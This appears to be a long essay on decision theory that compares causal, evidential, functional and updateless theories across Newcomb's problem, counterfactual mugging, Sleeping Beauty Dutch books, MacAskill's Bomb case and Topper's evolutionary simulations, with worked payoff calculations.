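The examples usually give the predictor an accuracy of 99%, but far less would do. Let a be the chance that it forecasts correctly, whichever policy the agent has. In Newcomb's problem the policies are worth:

- taking one box: a × $1,000,000
- taking both: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. The factor 2a − 1 is the difference between a one-boxer's chance of finding the million and a two-boxer's. This difference must exceed 0.1 percentage points, so a must be above Lewis's figure of 50.05%.

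In the transparent version, an agent who is willing to leave the $1,000 still takes it when the box is empty:

- leaving the $1,000 beside a full box: a × $1,000,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000
- taking both: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Now the policy costs her $1,000 only when she finds the box full. If the predictor is barely better than chance, she finds it full about half the time, so the gap needs to be only half as large. The threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same threshold if death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, because he pays the fare only if the driver rescues him.

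In counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay $100 on heads and may receive $10,000 on tails. The two outcomes are equally likely, so their probabilities cancel out. Let a be the probability that the predictor is right. Before the coin is flipped, paying has the higher expected value when (2a − 1) × $10,000 exceeds $100, so the predictor must be right more than 50.5% of the time. This threshold is higher than in Newcomb's problem because the prize is only 100 times the payment instead of 1,000 times.

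Everitt and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high, a predictor need not be much better than random. They mention people who predict whether a spouse will be faithful or an employee trustworthy. But a predictor's overall accuracy can mislead, because the gain from taking one box depends on how much more often the predictor fills the box for people who take one than for people who take both. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that forecasts "one box" for everyone is right 99% of the time, but it also fills the box for everyone, so taking only one gains nothing.

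An evidential agent applies the same test to Altair's parasite. Write s for the pleasure of adoring cats and B for the harm the symptoms do. She lets herself adore cats only if

s / B > P(symptoms | adores cats) − P(symptoms | does not)

This is the Newcomb inequality, with the pleasure replacing the $1,000 and the symptoms replacing the loss of the million. Followers of EDT and FDT agree on how large a gap in probability a predictor must produce, but followers of FDT deny that a gap produced by a parasite is a reason to avoid cats. In XOR blackmail, paying is not worthwhile when judged beforehand, however accurate the predictor is, because payers and refusers have termites equally often.

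### One decider or nine

A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh shows that updating can cause trouble even when nobody is predicting anything. Ten people who all want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider but says nothing about the others. Every decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation:

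| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, "yea" would be worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550 and "nay" would be worth $700, so they should plan to say "nay".

One of them then learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads, so she raises her probability of tails to 90%. If she assumes that all the deciders reason as she does, "yea" is now worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, and "nay" is still worth $700, so EDT recommends "yea". Every other decider reaches the same conclusion, and groups like hers raise $150 less on average than groups that follow the plan.

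Her update looks correct. She might have learned that she was not a decider, so she is updating on ordinary information and not on the fact that she exists. In 1,000 rounds, there would be about 500 deciders after heads and 4,500 after tails, so 90% of deciders would be in a tails round.

Her mistake is to combine that 90% with full credit for the donation. After tails, nine people each count the same $1,000 donation as the result of their own answer. The larger number of deciders has already raised her probability of tails, so crediting each of them with the whole donation counts them again. If each took credit for only her share, "yea" would be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110 and "nay" would be worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as $550 and $700, and "nay" is better.

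CDT doesn't settle the question for her, because her best answer depends on what she expects the other deciders to say, and either expectation comes true if all the deciders share it and act on it. Suppose she updates and expects the others to say "nay". If she says "yea", a tails round raises nothing, so "yea" is worth only $10 and she should say "nay". If she expects them to say "yea", "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" is worth $70, so she should say "yea".

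An updateless agent says "nay". Unlike paying on heads in counterfactual mugging, this choice is not costly. On heads, "nay" raises $600 more than "yea" would, and on tails, a lone "yea" among eight "nays" would raise nothing. EDT makes the costly choice here, because it says "yea" and so loses the charity $600 whenever the coin lands heads.

*SUDT*, a LessWrong post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, describes a problem with higher stakes. A coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, a predictor asks a million people to choose H or T, and on tails it asks one of them at random. Humanity survives if everyone the predictor asks names the side that came up. A person who updates on being asked thinks heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails, so she chooses H and expects the others to do the same. A group that reasons this way dooms humanity in 999 cases out of 1,000.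 *SUDT* calls the problem a "probably counterfactual mugging" because being asked makes tails very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Counting copies twice

The same double counting can happen to one person who loses her memory. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the days apart. Halfers say that on waking she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake up. Thirders say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. The Self-Indication Assumption also gives 1/3.

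Suppose someone offers her the same bet each time she wakes. A causal agent counts only the bet in front of her. An evidential agent assumes that she makes the same choice at every awakening, so she counts two bets if the coin landed tails. The table shows the weight of the bet's payoff on tails relative to its payoff on heads under each combination of views.

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1 | 2 |
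| Thirder | 2 | 4 |

Since the coin is fair and Sleeping Beauty bets twice if it lands tails, the correct weight for tails relative to heads, judged before the experiment, is 2. The causal thirder reaches 2 because she considers tails twice as likely as heads, and the evidential halfer reaches it by counting the payoffs of both bets. The evidential thirder does both, so she gives tails a weight of 4.

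This makes her vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose her money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes one from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder values the second bet at ⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × (2 × $5) = $0, so she accepts it if it pays a few cents more. She then loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads ($15 − $20) or tails (−$15 + 2 × $5).

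The causal halfer, whose weight of 1 is too low, has the opposite problem. She loses $5 to Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book, which combines bets on tails on Sunday with bets on heads at each awakening. Briggs proved that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books in problems like this one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers partly on this ground, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) also studies EDT paired with a form of halfing, as an alternative to asking which plan was best beforehand.

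Double counting can occur without memory loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example by Paul Christiano in which an agent assigns a probability of one half to a mathematical statement. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then indicates that the statement is true. She can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet is worth about −$9, so she should decline.

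But suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of her, each with a calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies have seen the same answer and will bet with her, compared with only 1% if it is false. After updating, she values the bet at 0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000, or about $0.88 per copy, and accepts. She has used the calculator's reliability once to form her belief and again to count the copies who bet with her, so she bets as if she were 99.99% sure.

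*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case in which halfing doesn't protect an evidential agent, although it seems to. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday, and sees only the colour of her room. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $9 otherwise.

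| Monday | Tuesday | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| white | black | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| black | white | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| black | grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows remain possible, and each contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders both give each row a probability of 1/3. Black and white are symmetrical in the problem, so an evidential agent assumes she would make the same choice in both. Accepting is then worth ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4, so she accepts. A causal agent counts only the bet in the white room, values it at ⅔ × $9 − ⅓ × $24 = −$2, and declines.

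The evidential agent goes wrong because she counts what she would do in a black room only in the rows that also include a white room. Seeing white has ruled out the bottom row, where accepting in a black room loses $24. Before the experiment, a policy of always accepting the waking bet is worth −$3, so an updateless evidential agent would decline the bet.

Conitzer explains why Briggs's proof doesn't help. From a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential halfer makes two mistakes. She counts an act several times if she faces similar choices elsewhere, and she gives too little probability to outcomes with many awakenings like this one. The mistakes cancel if the similar awakenings are also indistinguishable. White and black rooms are similar but easy to tell apart, so her probabilities are correct and nothing offsets the overcounting.

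An evidentialist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown that the colour of the room doesn't influence Beauty's decisions. The case doesn't need amnesia either, because two women who reason alike and share a bank account can replace the two awakenings and lose the same $2. Conitzer calls this a serious blow to EDT, but allows that it doesn't seem to apply where an act is evidence about something other than similar choices, such as a lesion or a demon's forecast.

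*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* draws a different lesson from these cases, namely that an agent's beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory she follows or whether she cares about her copies. It adds that an evidential agent who could commit herself on Sunday would commit to refusing the later bets, but that once she is awake without such a commitment, Sunday's calculation is no longer relevant to her. The point about beliefs is good, and an updateless agent can accept it. She can believe whatever the thirder or the halfer believes about the coin, as long as she chooses by the probabilities she held before she woke.

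The right choice for an updateless agent still depends on what she wants for her copies. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that Sleeping Beauty's decision problem is incomplete until we know this. Suppose that a coin toss creates one woman on heads and two identical women on tails, all of them updateless, and each can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If they care about their total winnings, they should pay up to 67 cents, as thirders would, because two tickets pay out on tails. If they have the same information but care about their average winnings, they should pay no more than 50 cents, as halfers would.

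## The Bomb case and what it means for a theory to do better

In most of the costly branches described so far, the agent loses money. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill devised one in which she dies. Critics and defenders of functional decision theory have argued about it ever since.

### A bomb, a note and $100

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if it expected her to take Right. Its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, it told her that it had expected her to take Right and so had put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has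 a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT both tell her to take Right. The bomb is there whatever she does, so she can either lose $100 or die.

FDT tells her to take Left. She supposes that her decision function outputs "Left". The simulation ran the same function, so it would have taken Left too, and the box would almost certainly be empty. An updateless agent gets the same answer by comparing policies. Write D for the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. On average, the policies cost:

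- taking Left: D / 10²⁴
- taking Right: $100

Left is better unless D is more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of a painful death.

Few people would object to those sums before the note arrives. The objection is that FDT still recommends Left to someone who has read the note.

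One commenter under MacAskill's post suspects that the stakes distort people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, though they take worse gambles every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If it errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and one of taking Right costs $100. Under FDT, an agent who has read the note should then pay $1,000 when she could pay $100. This is less horrifying than the original but still puzzling, so the objection does not depend entirely on the fear of burning to death.

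### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT breaks a basic rule here, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most utility. We need expected utility only because we are usually uncertain. When she is certain, she can simply compare the outcomes, and any plausible decision theory should let her do so.

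He anticipates the complaint that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever she counts as evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The second point works less well for Bomb. Suppose the agent can't inspect the bomb and has to rely on the note, and she thinks there is one chance in a billion that the predictor would leave such a note beside an empty box. If she knows that she is someone who takes Left, a false note is about 10¹⁵ times as likely as a wrong forecast. Even CDT would then recommend Left, unless D is more than about 10¹⁷ dollars. The predictor's enormous accuracy makes the case vivid, but it also means that even a tiny doubt about the note outweighs the chance of a wrong forecast. The version with the fine avoids this problem.

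Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to many cases besides Bomb. Once Parfit's hitchhiker is in the city, he knows he is safe, so the principle implies that he should not pay the driver, as several commenters pointed out to MacAskill. It also implies that an agent should take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem and refuse to pay on heads in counterfactual mugging. It does not apply to the original Newcomb problem, or to XOR blackmail, where the householder doesn't know whether she has termites. In practice, then, an agent who follows the principle gives no weight to branches that she knows did not happen. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore already has a reason to reject it, however obvious it seems to someone who updates.

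The LessWrong user Vaniver, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to MacAskill with a bet. A predictor stakes $2 against the agent's $1 on the toss of a fair coin. If the agent loses, she may pay or back out. If she wins, the predictor pays her only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever she loses, so she never collects, while one who pays her losses makes 50 cents a bet on average. The principle therefore prevents its followers from making an ordinary, favourable bet with anyone who can predict them but can't enforce payment.

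### Scoring the case from before the note

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, argues in comments on MacAskill's post that Bomb only seems to involve certainty. The description includes the predictor's error rate, which is a fact about what might have happened. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who takes Left would never receive the note, so what she should do after receiving it would be a question about an impossible situation.

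Demski proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a procedure, which he calls the "construction", that would put agents into that problem. He also proposes that we score agents by how they fare under the whole procedure. By that standard, taking Left is the better policy.

He compares this with how game theorists treat games with several moves. A player can choose the strategy with the best expected result as judged from the start of the game. Game theorists often also require the strategy to be best from every later position, including positions that the players will almost certainly never reach. CDT's answer to Bomb meets this requirement, which UDT drops.

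MacAskill replies that it is a mistake to judge a choice by one's earlier probabilities. He gives the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski correctly answers that the policy with the highest value beforehand is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, and under this policy she chooses hummus after the tasting. As with Dai's urn, an updateless agent can use what she learns.

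The defenders' analogies are weaker. Demski compares the agent facing the bomb with a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver compares MacAskill with someone who mocks the passengers on a crashed plane for boarding it. The gambler has already lost his stake and the passengers can't get off the plane, but the agent facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. Vaniver's bet with the predictor is a better comparison, because the loser can still back out.

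*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) also relies on rarity, arguing that if your decision theory makes you take Left, you will virtually never face the bomb. This is true, and it explains why the policy's expected loss is small, but it is little help to the one agent in 10²⁴ who does face the bomb. One commenter under that post goes further and argues that the scene MacAskill describes need not be real. A predictor can work out how an agent would respond to a note she will never receive, so her response matters even if the scene never takes place. Another commenter asks what a thought experiment could be about if the situation it describes isn't real. The first commenter is considering which response an agent should have when the predictor examines her, while the second is considering what she should do once she is looking at the bomb.

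The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a case in which the costly branch is common, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June 2026). Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and it wakes only those it expects to do so. Write W for the value of waking up and L for the harm of losing a leg. The policies are worth:

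- cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)
- keeping the leg: 0.001 × W

FDT recommends cutting off the leg as long as waking is worth even slightly more than the leg. Nearly everyone with this policy wakes up and has to carry it out, so nobody can dismiss that situation as too rare to matter. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the fare and thirty years in place of the drive. A person who would pay the driver but keep her leg therefore needs to explain the difference. If the difference is only how much she has to give up, her reason for paying the driver was not the one FDT gives.

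### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent also read a note about a bomb. FDT's advice depends on this.

Suppose first that the predictor simulated her without a note. Then its forecast depends only on what she does without one, and her response to a note can't affect it. Her best policy is to take Left unless a note says it contains a bomb, in which case she takes Right. This costs her $100 only when the predictor errs, or 10⁻²² dollars on average. A commenter under MacAskill's post concludes that UDT recommends Right in this version, so it poses no problem for the theory.

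If the simulation read the same note, the agent's response to it determines the forecast, and both UDT and FDT recommend Left. One commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) describes this version as a kind of blackmail. The agent gets the threatening note because the predictor expects her to give in.

Another commenter there finds an inconsistency in a predictor who always leaves an accurate note about its forecast. An agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, which would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues found the same problem in transparent Newcomb, and the same repair works here. The predictor should forecast only what the agent would do on reading that there is a bomb in Left.

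The defenders are therefore right that the case is incomplete, but a critic can easily complete it by stipulating that the simulation read the note and that the forecast concerned the agent's response to it. FDT then recommends Left, and the objection still applies.

### Whether the reader of the note might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT* argues instead that if the simulation reads the same note as the real agent, an agent reading it can't tell which of the two she is. So she does not take Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn, as MacAskill says she does. If she is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box.

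The post compares the agent in Bomb with someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss and can take a sealed box. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take it, because it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do "if the coin landed tails" is pointless, since she can't tell how it landed. The post argues that MacAskill makes a similar mistake by asking what the agent in Bomb should do given that the bomb is real.

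Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. One is to stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. But this knowledge can't affect her choice. If she took Right because she was conscious, an unconscious simulation might take Left, and the predictor would no longer be nearly infallible.

His other answer is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent. A selfish simulation wouldn't care about the woman who later faces the boxes, so it would have no reason to choose Left for her sake. The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of simulation accepts a version of this point. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me", so UDT can't represent someone who wants *this* person to survive and is indifferent to her duplicates. Many people seem to have such preferences. The commenter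 thinks this makes Bomb a sound argument against applying UDT to human beings, though not against giving it to an AI whose designers could choose its preferences.

Even for an agent who does care about the real woman, the simulation defence helps FDT less than it appears to, because it makes EDT recommend Left as well. Given that she takes Left, the reader of the note is almost certainly the simulation, since the real agent would read it only if the predictor had made a mistake. The expected loss is about D / 10²⁴. Given that she takes Right, the real agent loses $100. CDT gives no single answer. If the reader is confident that she will take Left, she thinks she is probably the simulation, and Left looks better. If she is confident that she will take Right, she thinks she is as likely to be real as simulated, and Right looks better. So if the defence succeeds, FDT and EDT give the same answer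 in Bomb, and the case is no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

The defence also fails if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. Another commenter under *Critiques of FDT* suggests that it might analyse the agent's brain and deduce what she would do. She would then have no reason to doubt that she and the bomb were real. FDT still recommends Left as long as the deduction depends on the output of her decision function. A defender who accepts this has to argue instead that we should judge choices from the agent's position before she sees the note.

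### Ways of keeping score

Both sides say their theory gets the agent more of what she wants. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what this means. In some passages they talk about the average result of facing a problem repeatedly, in others about how agents who follow a theory tend to fare, and in others about a restricted class of fair problems.

Two of the possible measures appear below. One is the average payoff of everyone who has a policy, and the other includes only those who have also made the observation in question, such as reading the note. The transparent Newcomb figures are for a predictor who is 99% accurate. The XOR blackmail figures are for an infallible predictor and a 10% chance of termites.

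| Problem | Policy | Average over everyone | Average after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | take Left | −D / 10²⁴ | −D |
| | take Right | −$100 | −$100 |
| Transparent Newcomb | leave the $1,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| | take both | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| | pay | −$100,900 | −$1,000 |

The average over everyone is higher with FDT's choice in all three problems. The average after the observation is always higher with EDT's choice, because EDT maximises that average.

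A critic of FDT who appeals to how people fare after reading the note in MacAskill's case therefore has to explain why the householder shouldn't pay the termite blackmailer. Causal theorists can answer that paying has no effect on the termites, but that appeals to another measure, which is just CDT's own way of comparing acts.

A third possibility is to ask what would happen if we gave someone a disposition, such as a willingness to take Left. In most problems with predictors, the answer matches the average outcome for everyone who has the disposition. The two can differ in the smoking lesion problem. Bentham's Bulldog says that followers of EDT do better in that problem because they smoke less and are healthier on average. That is true only if the lesion also influences which decision theory people follow. If it doesn't, followers of EDT get cancer as often as everyone else and miss the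 pleasure of smoking. Even if the lesion does have this influence, converting a person to EDT would not remove her lesion.

The same ambiguity affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that we should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. A commenter objects that once she has been born, her decision theory makes no difference to her genes. MacAskill treats her theory as news about her health, while the commenter asks what it would do for her. "Pleased to hear" suggests the first reading, which is how EDT evaluates options, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need the second to claim that FDT helps her.

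MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, so good players follow rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. He reads CDT and EDT as standards for acts. Most of what Yudkowsky and Soares write supports FDT as a procedure, and he thinks the best procedure for a real person would be a set of rough habits rather than any of these theories. On his view, taking Left can be the wrong act even if it comes from a disposition worth having.

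Demski denies that the theories are on an equal footing, with each best by its own measure. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and can choose how she will decide in later problems would often choose FDT, whereas one who already follows FDT would keep it. This counts in favour of designing or training an agent to follow FDT. Whether it also gives the agent a reason to follow FDT when she is already looking at the bomb depends on whether a plan that was best beforehand still binds her.

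### "Why ain'cha rich?" and fair problems

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. David Lewis, a two-boxer, used the taunt as the title of his 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". He answered that two-boxers never had a million to choose, because the predictor had already left the closed box empty by the time they faced the boxes.

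Evidentialists usually ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem evidentialists take both boxes too, so followers of FDT can ask them the same question. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, is not persuaded. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he holds that people who leave the $1,000 behind are acting irrationally and happen to end up rich.

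Yudkowsky answers the charge that predictors reward irrationality by distinguishing two kinds of benefactor. One pays people who choose by alphabetical order and pays nothing to anyone who picks the same option for another reason. A theory that recommended alphabetical choice would make its followers rich, but nobody would think this showed that the theory was correct. The predictor in Newcomb's problem instead pays anyone it expects to take one box, whether their reason is EDT, FDT or a religious vow. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, and they claim that FDT does best in all fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

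MacAskill considers this weak because they don't define the class precisely. Bentham's Bulldog tries to show that it is arbitrary. He imagines a predictor that gives $1 million to people who would take both boxes *in Newcomb's problem* and nothing to those who would take one. Causal theorists would then be rich. He finds this no more unfair than Newcomb's problem, since each ties a reward to what someone would do in a decision problem.

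*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply that appeared soon afterwards, calls this case "Newcomb's Revenge". If the simulated agent knows that her answer might determine the prize in the other problem, FDT tells her to take both boxes, and she gets the million. FDT loses only if the predictor deceives the simulation into thinking that it faces an ordinary Newcomb problem. The reply argues that if we allow this deception, we can just as easily invent "Newcomb's Apology", which uses it to reward people who take one box. If we give the two cases equal weight, they cancel out. The same is true of any two cases in which a predictor rewards agents for following one theory or the other. That leaves only problems without such tricks for comparing the theories, and FDT does well in them.

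The cancelling depends on the equal weights, which the post assumes because the cases are symmetrical. A commenter makes the more basic objection that one could define a fair problem as one that doesn't punish people for choosing the act with the best effects. By this definition Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor leaves the box empty for exactly those people.

A fairer comparison pairs Newcomb's problem with its own mirror image, in which the predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to take *both*. With perfect forecasts, the payoffs are:

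| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The mirror image | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

A follower of FDT changes her choice when the predictor's rule is reversed, so the reversal doesn't favour CDT. It should if the predictor favoured FDT as such, so this result supports Yudkowsky's claim that Newcomb's problem rewards a choice and not a theory. It doesn't show that average payoff is the right measure of rationality. It also gives FDT's defenders no way to exclude Bomb, where the predictor again responds only to which box the agent would take.

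### The Yankees and the Red Sox

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case, in *No Regrets* (2008), in which the evidentialist ends up poor. The Yankees and the Red Sox are going to play a long series of games, of which the Yankees will win 90%. Mary bets on one team before each game:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Bets on the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

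Just before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she is going to win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them brings $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So she always backs the Red Sox and, on average, loses 70 cents a game, while Arntzenius's causal theorist always backs the Yankees and makes 70 cents a game.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in *Arntzenius on "Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (2012) that this average covers the wrong set of bets. It mixes games in which Mary has heard that she will win with games in which she has heard that she will lose. Among bets she makes after the same news, good or bad, those on the Red Sox leave her with more money. In Newcomb's original problem, by contrast, everyone has the same information, so it is legitimate to compare the average winnings of people who take one box and people who take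 two.

This is a good defence of EDT, but an evidentialist who insists on comparing only people with the same information can't use average payoffs to criticise someone who takes both transparent boxes. They should also think that the householder who pays the termite blackmailer has done well. Ahmed accepts both results.

Ahmed and Price also argue that Arntzenius's case is subtly incoherent. The case is certainly odd if Mary can respond differently to different announcements. Suppose she resolves to back the Yankees if told that she will win and the Red Sox if told that she will lose. Before a game that the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would then be false. The opposite resolution has the same problem before a game that the Yankees are going to win. The predictor can speak truthfully before every game only if Mary's policy is to back the same team whatever she hears. An updateless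 agent compares the two policies of this kind and backs the Yankees.

The causal theorist's position is harder to defend than Arntzenius suggests. If she expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, which gives her a reason to switch. She makes her 70 cents a game only if she keeps relying on the Yankees' record and ignores what the announcement implies about each game.

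### An evolutionary simulation

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the matter by experiment. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Both players get 7 if they both cooperate and 4 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. One third of the agents always defect, representing CDT, another third always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT.

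Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that correctly identifies the other's type 90% of the time. The FDT agents reason that another FDT agent who sees the same signal will make the same choice. They therefore cooperate when the signal indicates FDT and defect otherwise. In the first round the expected payoffs are 6.8 for FDT, 6.1 for CDT and 3.1 for the cooperators.

In each generation the agents play 100 rounds. Then 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies, and 0.1% changes type at random. Higher earners are more likely to reproduce, and lower earners are more likely to die. Over 750 generations the FDT agents come to dominate. When signals are right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never find it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behave like CDT agents and do equally well. They start to win when accuracy reaches about 65%. FDT agents also take over when they start as a small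 minority, but only because random changes of type occasionally increase their numbers. Without those changes, CDT agents keep their lead of about nine to one.

A second simulation uses the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is 99% accurate. A follower of FDT expects 9,910 and a follower of CDT expects 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT soon dominated in three of the first six runs. A third simulation has players guess two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at 78% FDT and 22% CDT, though Topper had handicapped the CDT agents by programming them to leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average.

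These results show that a disposition to cooperate with one's own kind can be advantageous even when the signals are unreliable. They don't show which theory is right, because an agent's success in the simulation depends on the average payoff of her type. MacAskill could accept all the numbers and still say that anyone who sees two full boxes is rational to take the second.

The result in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on honest signals. In a population of FDT agents, a new type that sent the FDT signal but always defected would at first earn 9.4 a round, while the FDT agents earned 6.7 from each other. It would spread until they stopped trusting the signal. Any creature with a fixed habit of cooperating when it sees the right signal would also do as well as an FDT agent, without reasoning as FDT requires. Topper left EDT out because of its problems and its unpopularity, although it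 also recommends cooperating with an agent whose choice is likely to match one's own.

A simulation of Bomb would favour FDT even more decisively, though it would be even less informative. Ten thousand agents playing 100 rounds in each of 750 generations would face the boxes 750 million times. If they all took Left, the chance that any of them would ever find a bomb there would be less than one in a quadrillion.

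## Whether a plan that was best beforehand still binds

A critic can accept every calculation that favours a policy of paying and still refuse to pay when the time comes. All sides agree that an agent who can commit to paying before a predictor examines her should do so. They disagree about an agent who made no commitment, is now in the costly branch, and is free to choose the act that leaves her with more money.

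### The argument from precommitment

Applied to counterfactual mugging, the argument for paying has four steps:

1. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $5,050 and a policy of refusing is worth $100.
2. An agent who could bind herself to either policy before the toss should therefore bind herself to paying.
3. If she should have bound herself to an act, she should perform it when the time comes, even if nothing binds her.
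4. So she should pay on heads.

The first step is arithmetic. Followers of CDT accept the second because binding herself would cause the predictor to expect payment, and followers of EDT accept it too. Critics reject the third because handing over $100 after the coin has landed heads gains her nothing, even though binding herself before the toss would have given her an even chance of $10,000.

Suppose a homeowner should have insured her house in January but forgot. If the year passes without a fire, nobody thinks she should then send a premium to an insurer she never contacted. Comparing this to paying the predictor is slightly unfair to defenders of paying, because the predictor needs no contract. If the coin had landed tails, it would have paid anyone who was going to pay on heads, so someone who pays was covered from the start.

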